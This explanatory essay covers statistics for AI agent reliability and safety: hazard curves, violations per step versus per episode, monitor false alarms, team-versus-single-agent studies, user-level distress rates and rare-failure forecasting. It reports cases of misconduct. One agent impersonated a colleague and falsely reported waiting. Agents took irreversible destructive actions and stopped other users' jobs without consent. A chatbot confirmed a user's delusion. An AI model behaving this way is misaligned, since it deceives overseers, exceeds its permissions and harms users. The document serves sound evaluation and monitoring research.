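Recovery can matter more than the error rate. With the rates in the table, computer-use agents would solve at most about 32% of tasks: the 17% of runs without a mistake, plus 19% of the rest. If they recovered as often as the software-engineering agents, the limit would be 77%, even if they made just as many first mistakes. These are upper limits because some runs fail without any single decisive mistake. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery to feedback. The software agents' own reasoning missed the mistake in 76% of cases, but a failing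 test or an error message often led them to fix it anyway. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but lacked a comparable way to check a fix. Mistakes in the computer-use tasks may also have been harder to recover from.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* is more pessimistic about recovery. It analyses 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, with Claude as the annotator. In 68 runs, evidence against the agents' mistaken belief appeared before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. A problem was flagged in 31% of runs, and no response fully removed the error. That last result partly reflects the choice of runs, because a run in which a response worked would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Failed runs can therefore show how recovery goes wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does.

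Among the runs with comparable step counts, the fault that led to failure occurred a median of 18% of the way through. If every step had the same low chance of introducing such a fault, faults would be spread evenly and the median would be near 50%. This suggests that faults are more likely at the start, but failing agents often repeat the same actions for a long time, which lengthens the run and makes the original fault appear earlier relative to its length.

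### Time horizons and half-lives

METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task it completes half the time. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Most employers would want a success rate well above 50%, so it matters how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises.

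Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple answer. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. If *h* is that horizon and *t* the length of the task,

chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the horizon for a success rate *q* is *h* × ln *q* / ln 0.5. An agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% therefore has a horizon of about 8.7 hours (27 × 0.322) at 80% and about 23 minutes (27 hours × 0.0145) at 99%.

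METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, were 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. A constant hazard predicts 19 minutes at 80%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. People fit the model much less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. (Ord puts the constant-hazard prediction for 12 hours at about 6%, but halving every hour and a half gives 0.4%.)

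The gap at 80% is now hard to dismiss as noise in one model, because it appears in nine of the ten most capable models in METR's more recent public data. Their fitted 80% horizons are less than a quarter of their 50% horizons, while a constant hazard predicts almost a third. However, METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve, so the 80% horizons aren't separate measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a horizon as the task length at which an agent "is predicted to succeed" at a given rate. The fitted curve is *log-logistic*, 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*), where *t* is task length, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls.

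In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted *Weibull* curves, which replace *t*/*h* in the half-life formula with (*t*/*h*)^*κ*. A *κ* of 1 means a constant hazard, and a lower value means a hazard that falls over time. It was below 1 for every model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. The choice of curve makes a large difference to the 27-hour example:

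| Assumed curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 27 hours | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Log-logistic, *β* = 1 | 27 hours | 6.8 hours | 16 minutes |
| Weibull, *κ* = 0.6 | 27 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.4 minutes |

If the hazard falls during a task and the 50% horizon stays fixed, more of the failures come early, so the agent does worse on short tasks than it would with a constant hazard, and better on tasks beyond the 50% horizon. The log-logistic and Weibull curves fit METR's data about equally well, but in the fits that Ord describes, their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR's data therefore can't establish how long a task an agent can do with 99% reliability, and quoting a single figure, such as 23 minutes, would be a mistake.

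The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. But such an error mostly rescales the results. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

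### Whether the hazard falls within a task

The hazard can fall across METR's tasks even if an agent doesn't become more reliable as it works, because the tasks differ in difficulty. A mixture of tasks with different constant hazards produces a falling average hazard, as in the example of the difficult and easy episodes. Ord pointed this out in a footnote in 2025.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that any log-logistic curve with *β* of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, or from tasks in which the hazard rises as the agent works. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the curve is identical in both.

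Running each task more than once can help. Under a constant hazard, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as hard as succeeding once at a two-hour task with the same hazard. If the hazard rises within a task, failure is more likely in the second hour than in the first, so two one-hour runs are easier than one two-hour run. If the hazard falls, they are harder. In Zhao's model, the total hazard over a task of length *t* is proportional to *t*^*k*. Two runs double this total, so succeeding at both is as hard as succeeding at one run that is 2^(1/*k*) times as long. That is 1.4 times as long for *k* = 2 (a rising hazard), twice as long for *k* = 1 (a constant hazard), and four times as long for *k* = 0.5 (a falling hazard).

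Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older release, the estimated hazard rose for all five of the most capable models, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to avoid faults that runs in the same batch might share. In the newer release, it rose for three of the five models that allowed such a comparison. But when Zhao used only the tasks that METR had timed people doing, none of the ten most capable models in that release showed a clearly rising hazard.

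The evidence for a rising hazard is therefore tentative and depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, for example that long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones. Even a *k* above 1 wouldn't prove that errors build up, because difficulty for an agent may grow faster than the time a person needs. Testing this would require giving agents the same task at several lengths.

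So the hazard may fall on average across many tasks even if it rises within each one. We can use the average across tasks to estimate whether a randomly chosen run will last another hour. But to predict what happens when a particular task is made twice as long, we need the hazard within that task, which may not fall.

### Violations per step and per episode

For safety, the error that matters is often a violation, such as deleting a file without permission. Suppose two agents each make 1,000 runs of 100 steps. Agent A commits violations on 1% of its steps, and all of these violations occur in 5% of its runs. Agent B commits violations on 0.5% of its steps, and each violation occurs independently of the others.

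| In 1,000 runs of 100 steps | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 1,000 | 500 |
| Violations per step | 1% | 0.5% |
| Runs with at least one violation | 50 (5%) | about 394 (39%) |
| Violations per affected run | 20 | 1.3 |

B is twice as safe as A per step but about eight times as dangerous per episode. To match A per episode, B would have to cut its per-step error rate to about 0.05%.

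B is the better agent if every violation does separate damage, as when an agent sends unwanted emails, but A is better if the first violation does nearly all the damage, as when an agent reveals a password. A also benefits more from supervision. A monitor that stopped every run at its first violation would leave A with 50 violations and B with 394, so A would be better by either count. A monitor with only a 20% chance of detecting each violation would still catch A in 99% of its bad runs, after about five violations on average, but would catch B in only 24%.

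The order can also reverse when violations are independent for both agents, because one takes more steps. An agent that commits violations on 0.2% of steps and takes 300 steps has a 45% chance of at least one violation. An agent that commits violations on 0.4% of steps but takes only 50 steps has an 18% chance. The same happened with flights and car journeys, where a lower risk per kilometre didn't make up for the extra distance.

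An agent's mistakes can lengthen its run, and the extra steps lower its error rate per step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner a question. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. It made two serious mistakes in 98 actions, or about 2%. Without the 81 turns of waiting, the rate would have been two in 17, or about 12%.

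Dividing by the number of steps a task needs would avoid this. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines a task's horizon roughly as the number of actions required to complete it, regardless of which system attempts it. That number is often hard to know, so counting violations per completed task may be more practical.

Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their 2,518 runs. Given the average lengths of the runs, about 0.08% of steps were unsafe, but as many as 2.6% of runs could have included an unsafe action. About three quarters of the actions were irreversible, and most of these were destructive operations on files, data or databases. When a single action can do permanent damage, the share of runs with an unsafe action is usually more informative than the share of steps.

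### False alarms of monitors

The same arithmetic applies to monitors, which watch an agent and raise alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions, and its false alarms are independent, it will raise at least one in 18% of harmless episodes of 200 actions. Suppose that one episode in 1,000 contains a real violation and the monitor catches them all. Out of 10,000 episodes, it would flag about 1,820, and only ten of those would contain a real violation. To keep false alarms to 1% of harmless episodes, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 20,000, and a monitor that flags so few actions would probably miss more real violations.

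Clustering can also reverse the ranking of monitors. Suppose a second monitor wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless actions, but only in 3% of episodes, perhaps because one unusual program triggers it repeatedly. Its false alarm rate is three times the first monitor's per action but one sixth of it per episode. A reviewer who reads every flagged action would prefer the first monitor, which produces 0.2 false alarms per episode against 0.6, while a user whose work stops at the first alarm would prefer the second.

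The choice of unit also affects how developers train and score monitors. Most steps are correct even in failed runs, so a monitor that never raises an alarm is right about most steps but catches no mistakes. Rahman and colleagues faced a similar problem when they trained a small model to find mistakes. If they had averaged its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong steps, a model that approved everything would have scored 50%. If they had rewarded it only for judging every step of a run correctly, it would have had almost nothing to learn from, because one misjudged step in a long run would have reduced the reward to zero. They instead multiplied the two accuracies, so that approving everything scored zero, and added a smaller reward for correctly judging whether the run contained a mistake.

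The large general-purpose models tested as judges did badly. The best ones found the exact first mistake in 27% of failed software-engineering runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. Even when judging only whether a run had failed, every judge either flagged too many correct runs or missed too many failed ones. Simpler monitors don't solve this, since searching the actions for suspicious patterns missed 77% of the unsafe ones. When harm comes from a sequence of steps that each look harmless, a monitor that judges one action at a time may miss it, however sensitive it is.

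## From one run to teams of agents and populations of users

A developer may know how often one agent fails in one episode and still not know how a team of such agents will behave, or how many people failures will affect once millions use the product. A team's behaviour depends on how its agents divide the work and respond to each other. The number of people affected depends on how much each person uses the product and on whether the same people keep encountering failures.

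### One agent and a team of nine

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same jobs to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running on the same model. In one job, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, because treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Reaching 95% meant catching 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents knew both goals and had to choose a balance between them.

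In the team, a project manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders, who couldn't message each other. In a second job with the same structure, the agents built a news recommender that had to attract views without recommending misinformation. The table shows how many percentage points worse the teams did than single agents on the safety goal.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
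|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. Its sepsis teams missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 cases than a single agent did. Even if the single agent caught every case, the teams caught at most about 41% on average. Teams of the weaker Sonnet 4.6 were therefore safer, provided a single Sonnet 4.6 agent caught more than about 42%. A test of single agents could easily rank these two models in the wrong order for someone who plans to deploy teams.

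Catching fewer cases lowers a team's safety score but also saves money, so a lower score doesn't mean that the team wrote a worse program. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one because, they say, it reflects what a fully informed and well-aligned decision-maker would choose. That seems fair for the sepsis job, where the instructions said that a missed case is fatal.

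### Why the teams were less safe

The study attributes much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent keeps to its own part of the job and none looks after the whole. An AI model read the records of each sepsis run and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three were rarer in teams, even though a team had nine agents who could have run the test.

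Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis job. When Srinivasan and colleagues compared runs with the same pattern of testing, noticing and fixing, the gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. But most of that reduction comes from attempts to fix the program, which explain 13 of the 24 points, while testing and noticing explain only about 7. An attempted fix is so close to the final result that we should expect it to explain a lot. The model that labelled the runs also knew how each had ended, although it had been instructed not to reason backwards from the outcome. On the recommender job, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. Diffusion of responsibility is a plausible cause in the sepsis teams, but the evidence that it explains the gap in general is weak.

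Several obvious remedies didn't reliably work, including adding a group chat and having agents review each other's code, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder to take responsibility for the whole system didn't close the sepsis gap either. The best remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. On the sepsis job, this raised the average score by 32 points, to slightly above the single agent's. The specification alone raised it by 15 points without making agents test more, so it probably works by making each coder more cautious. On the recommender job, the combination brought every model to within a few points of the single agent, except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

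Agents in the study also wrote consulting proposals. Opus 4.1 showed a clear gap on this task, and most of the other models showed a smaller one. All the models were from Anthropic, so teams of other companies' models may behave differently.

### One agent for each user

The agents in those teams shared a goal, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents working for different people who have to share something scarce. In each of 77 scenarios, it compared a team with one agent per user to a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. The table gives results for teams whose agents could message each other.

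| What users shared | Measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for code changes | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar, facts in one call | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
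| A clinic's calendar, facts spread over several calls | The same | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, and one user had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

When the agents on a team shared a computing budget, larger teams had more idle agents. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, or from 2.6 active agents per team to 1.6. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 82% to 25%, but the number of active agents per team rose from 3.3 to 4. The larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, which may account for some of these changes.

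A good result for the group can be bad for some of its members. Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5's agents never did. Yet episodes with such interference usually had higher group scores than other episodes of the same scenario. An evaluator who measured only the value of the completed work would count the interference as a success and miss the harm to the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk.

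The remedies depended on the setting. With the computing budget, adding a lead agent told to prioritize the most valuable jobs made teams of four and eight outperform the coordinator. For the group meals and trips, letting only a lead place the order made no real difference. The problem there was that agents often placed the order before reading each other's messages. When orders were blocked until the agent had read them, 73% of the episodes that Opus 5 had failed succeeded. Paliskara and colleagues also reran the failed episodes unchanged, and 45% succeeded. Without this control, the block would have seemed more than twice as effective as it was.

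### What a fair comparison has to hold constant

Tests of single agents can't reveal these effects, because an agent working alone has nobody to leave a problem to and no other user's job to stop. Even knowing exactly how often each agent makes each choice may not be enough to predict how a group will perform. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups of nine agents. Each agent could send a request to A or B, or wait, and a group finished all its jobs only if at least six requests went to A and at least two to B. When the agents within each group saw different random numbers in their prompts, they chose A 158 times out of 216, against 160 in the comparison condition. But the choices within groups were now mixed enough for nine groups to finish all their jobs. If all the agents in each group had made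 the same choice, no group could have finished, however many agents chose A overall.

A fair comparison between one agent and a team should use the same model, task, tools and total computing budget, and should score the team's result once instead of averaging over agents. The instructions also have to match, so Srinivasan and colleagues rightly included single agents with extra safety instructions, because some of their remedies added such instructions to the teams.

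Information is harder to match. Paliskara and colleagues' coordinator saw every user's request, while each team agent started with only its own user's, so the gap combines the effect of having several agents with the effect of splitting up what they know. The clinic results help to separate the two. When the facts came in over several calls, Opus 5's teams missed some urgent patients, but in 57% of those misses the agent responsible had all the facts by its last action. Messaging didn't help, as Opus 5's teams succeeded 81% of the time without it and about 70% with it across both kinds of clinic scenario.

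Better instructions later raised the success rate of Opus 5's clinic teams from about 70% to 95%, so the teams' problem was fixable. The coordinator's success rate was 84%, but its runs did not use the new instructions, so these results don't show that teams are better than coordinators.

### From messages to users and totals

A company with millions of users can report a problem as a share of messages, conversations or users, or as a total.

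| Figure | Question it answers | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | How much of the traffic shows the problem? | A labelled random sample of messages |
| Share of conversations | How likely is a conversation to include it? | Whole conversations |
| Share of users in a week | How many of the people using the product does it involve? | Records that link each person's conversations |
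| Total in a week | How many cases are there to deal with? | One of these rates and the matching amount of use |

Conversations need separate labels because, as OpenAI notes, signs of risk can be spread across messages that look ordinary one at a time. To get from messages to users, we also need to know how concentrated the problem is:

share of users affected = share of messages affected × messages per user / affected messages per affected user.

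OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both kinds of rate for three problems. The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive announced the month the report was published, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
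|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

In the first row, the share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. We therefore can't use the two figures to work out how many such messages each affected person sends.

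The definitions do match for psychosis and mania. The share of users is seven times the share of messages, so by the formula, an affected person sends one seventh as many messages with these signs as the average user sends in total. If the average user sent 35 messages a week, an affected person would send five with these signs. The sevenfold ratio is uncertain because of rounding. The published 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the ratio could be between about 4 and 15.

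Weekly figures can't be converted into yearly ones without more data. If the same people show signs of suicidal planning every week, 0.15% of users are affected in a year, but if different people do each week, the yearly figure is 7.8%. We also can't add the rows together, since some people show signs of more than one problem.

OpenAI warns that its detection produces false positives, which matter a lot when the problem is this rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users without the problem, about 400,000 of the 1.2 million would be false positives.

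These rates also measure distress among users, not failures by the model. ABC7 News reports that OpenAI admits ChatGPT doesn't direct people to help such as crisis lines 9% of the time. The 9% appears to come from a test in which the model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations. OpenAI chose such test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and says the error rates don't represent ordinary use. So it would be a mistake to multiply 9% by 1.2 million and conclude that ChatGPT handles 108,000 people badly each week. For real traffic, OpenAI says only that undesired responses fell by about 65%, and doesn't give the starting rate.

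### When the rate falls and the total rises

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives a newer figure of more than 900 million weekly users, but no new rates of distress. If the share with signs of suicidal planning had stayed at 0.15%, the number of such users would have grown from 1.2 million to 1.35 million. If the share had fallen by a tenth, to 0.135%, the number would still have risen slightly, to 1.215 million.

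The share of users can also rise while the share of conversations falls, as in this made-up example.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 150 million |
| Conversations per user per week | 5 | 10 |
| Harmful share of conversations | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Harmful conversations per week | 500,000 | 900,000 |
| Users affected, if each has one harmful conversation | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The share of conversations that were harmful fell by 40%, but the number of harmful conversations rose by 80% and a typical user's weekly risk rose by a fifth. If each affected user in the second period had three harmful conversations, only 0.2% of users would have been affected, and the risk per user would have fallen. An engineer checking whether an update improved the model needs the rate per conversation, as long as people are still asking about the same things. Someone planning crisis services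 needs the total number of people affected.

### Conversations that weaken users' judgement

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used the conversation as their unit in *Who's in Charge?*. They had AI models classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement, or take over personal decisions. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or roughly 1 in 1,300.

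Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The 100 million is an assumption, and the rate may differ for other products. About 40% of the conversations with Claude were about software development, where such problems were rare, so a chatbot that people use more for personal advice would probably have a higher rate.

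The study didn't follow users from one conversation to the next, so we don't know how many people were involved. At 76,000 conversations a day, a week's 532,000 conversations could involve as many as 532,000 people, or fewer than 76,000 if the same people came back every day. The 0.076% also isn't comparable with OpenAI's similar figure of 0.07% for psychosis and mania, because the first is a share of conversations in which the AI's answers might distort beliefs and the second is a share of users who show symptoms.

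Potential harm is easier to count than actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. Sharma and colleagues think the true share is higher, because people may act on bad advice and never tell the chatbot. Counting complaints wouldn't solve this, since users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average.

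The study also found that such potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. It measured this rate per *rated* conversation, because Anthropic keeps conversations for longer when users have given feedback on them. Some of the rise may come from changes in who gives feedback, so the trend doesn't establish that the rate among all conversations rose.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in a test

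All of these counts come from products already in use. Before a release, a developer may have only a thousand test requests, while users will send billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to estimate the risk at that scale even when every test answer was harmless.

The method starts by estimating, for each test request, the probability that the model gives a harmful answer. A request that always seems to produce a refusal may still have a probability of one in 10,000. Most of the danger usually comes from the few worst requests, so the method extrapolates from those. Let *p*(*n*) be the probability that only one request in *n* reaches or exceeds. For large *n*, the method assumes that

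−ln *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*s*),

where *C* and *s* are constants. This makes −ln(−ln *p*) a straight line when plotted against ln *n*, and Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten worst requests in the test.

Suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 0.0045% probability of getting a harmful answer and the worst of 1,000 has a 0.09% probability. The values of −ln *p* are 10 and 7, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *p* by 0.7. The next two values are 4.9 and 3.43, which give forecasts of 0.7% for the worst of 10,000 requests and 3.2% for the worst of 100,000. Combining the probabilities of all the requests, as with repeated attacks, gives the chance that at least one answer is harmful.

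Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000 from samples of 100 to 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the worst ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, the more dangerous mistake before a release, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

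Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. A smaller test sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword. In that test, the forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

The method has trouble when ten requests are too few to show the shape of the extremes, or when the test was too small to include the most dangerous kind of request. It also assumes that users will send the same sorts of requests as the testers did, which is false when attackers adapt to the model or customers find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Going from a thousand requests to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. They argue that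 this requires only a somewhat longer line on the graph, but their experiments did not test whether the line stays straight that far.

Feng and colleagues use a beta distribution to forecast the effect of more attempts at the same requests, while Jones and colleagues forecast the effect of more requests of the same kind. A product with many persistent attackers faces both increases.

With a billion requests a day, at least one failure a day is practically certain whether the failure rate is one in 100 million or one in a million. But the expected number of failures is 10 a day at the lower rate and 1,000 at the higher one, so a developer comparing two models should forecast the number of failures as well as the chance of at least one.

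After release, developers can look for failures in real conversations. OpenAI has AI models review millions of them for misaligned behaviour, including some that users apparently didn't notice. Developers then don't have to guess what people will ask, but they find a failure only after a user has encountered it.

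## Pooled averages and independent observations

An overall failure rate that combines different kinds of requests depends on the mix of requests as well as on the model, so an uneven mix can rank two models in the wrong order. A rate based on many answers to the same few prompts looks more precise than it is. This repetition usually doesn't change the ranking, but it can make a chance difference between models look well established.

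### Better on every kind of request and worse overall

In this made-up example, two models each handle 1,000 requests.

| Requests | Model A | Failures | Model B | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 9 (1%) | 500 | 4 (0.8%) |
| Risky | 100 | 20 (20%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |
| All | 1,000 | 29 (2.9%) | 1,000 | 84 (8.4%) |

B fails less often than A on both routine and risky requests, but almost three times as often overall, because half of B's requests are risky, compared with a tenth of A's. Each overall rate is a weighted average, like the rate for Fable 5.1 and its fallback model.

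B fails less often than A whenever both models get the same mix of requests. If 10% of requests were risky, B would fail on 2.3% and A on 2.9%. At 50%, the rates would be 8.4% and 10.5%. But if A's share of risky requests stays at 10%, B looks worse once its share exceeds about 14%. A company that sends its hardest requests to its safest model could easily produce figures like these.

This is Simpson's paradox, named after a short 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* credits Karl Pearson (1899) and George Yule (1903) with pointing it out first. In Simpson's medical example, a treatment is associated with better survival among men and among women, but survival is the same with or without it when the two groups are combined.

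The best-known real case is a 1975 study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which had admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. Research Features' *Simple formula demystifies Simpson's paradox* reports that only four of the 85 departments showed significant bias against women, while six showed it against men. Women had applied more often than men to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. These ten results are weaker evidence of bias than they seem, because about four of 85 departments would look biased by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

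### When the overall rate is the right one

Simpson noticed that whether the combined or the separate figures make more sense depends on how the data came about. If users or the company decided which requests each of the two models above received, we should compare the models on each kind of request, and B is the safer one.

Now suppose that A and B are agents given similar tasks, and that a task became risky because of something the agent did, such as asking for permission to delete files when it only needed to read them. B made 500 of its tasks risky, compared with 100 for A. The overall rates of 8.4% and 2.9% are then the right comparison, because taking needless risks is part of what makes B dangerous. Comparing the agents only on tasks of the same kind would leave out this difference. So before splitting the results into groups, an evaluator should check whether the system influenced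 which group a case ended up in.

The overall rate is also the right one for a team that has to repair the damage, whoever chose the requests.

### From groups to individuals

A related mistake is to assume that a pattern among groups holds for the individuals in them. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the classic demonstration. Among individual Americans, being foreign-born had a weak positive correlation with being illiterate (0.118). Among states, the correlation between the percentage foreign-born and the percentage illiterate was −0.526. Immigrants were slightly less likely to be able to read than people born in the country, but they tended to settle in states where literacy was already high, so states with more immigrants had higher literacy.

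Selvin named this mistake the *ecological fallacy* in 1958. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) quotes Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer, who trace the idea to a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. They add that correlations tend to be much higher among groups than among individuals.

The same mistake is easy to make with AI. Suppose the companies whose staff use AI agents most have the fewest data leaks. Agents could still be causing leaks at every one of them if large companies both use agents more and have better security teams. To find out, we would need to know which leaks involved an agent.

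### Bias training that helps on average

An overall improvement can also hide harm to one group of cases. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small open models to avoid gender bias and then tested them for other biases, such as those about age, religion and physical appearance. The training used 3,847 multiple-choice questions about gender from the BBQ benchmark. Half of BBQ's questions give enough information to answer, and for the other half the right choice is "unknown" or something similar.

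Accuracy across all questions rose for every kind of bias in every model. The average gain was 14.5 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. The results change when we separate the two halves, most of all for questions about physical appearance.

| Change in accuracy, physical appearance | All questions | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
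| Mistral 7B | +6.5 points | −11.0 | +25.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +3.0 points | −14.3 | +20.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +3.2 points | −2.4 | +8.8 |

After the training, all three models were more likely to pick a person when the text gave them no grounds to. Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.6 points for sexual orientation and 4.0 for disability, although its overall accuracy on both topics rose.

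Each model faced the same questions before and after training, so the overall change is roughly an average of the changes in the two halves. The total improved because a large gain in one half outweighed a loss in the other. Paraschou and colleagues connect this to Simpson's paradox, but strictly, that would require both halves to get worse while the total improved, which can't happen if the mix of questions stays the same.

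The overall figures still depend on the share of questions that are ambiguous, which BBQ's design sets at half. If more than about 59% of the questions about physical appearance had been ambiguous, Llama's overall accuracy on them would have fallen. The break-even points for Mistral and Qwen are about 70% and 78%. When someone uses a model to judge job applicants from a few lines of text, the share of ambiguous cases may be well above all three thresholds, so accuracy on the ambiguous questions is a better guide for them than the average.

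The size of the losses is less certain than the table suggests. Qwen's loss is about 19 of 788 questions. Mistral's accuracy is calculated only over readable answers, and the training also taught it to answer in a readable format. As a share of all ambiguous questions, its accuracy fell from about 85% to 78%, a drop of 7.6 points instead of 11. The significance tests also need checking, because one p-value in the paper is 1.611 and a p-value can't exceed 1.

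Averaging over kinds of bad behaviour causes the same problem as averaging over kinds of question. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. Models with similar overall rates of misalignment could behave very differently, which is another reason to distrust the combined safety scores that Gringras examined.

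### How much repeated answers add

Suppose a tester gives a model 50 prompts, 100 times each, and finds that 10% of the 5,000 answers are harmful. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be 0.8 percentage points. But some prompts are much more likely than others to get a harmful answer, so we learn little from the hundredth answer to a prompt that we didn't learn from the first 99.

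Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the *design effect*, which they owe to Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

where *m* is the number of answers per prompt and *r* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative. If *r* is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, and the 5,000 answers are worth about 163. The margin of error is then 4.6 points.

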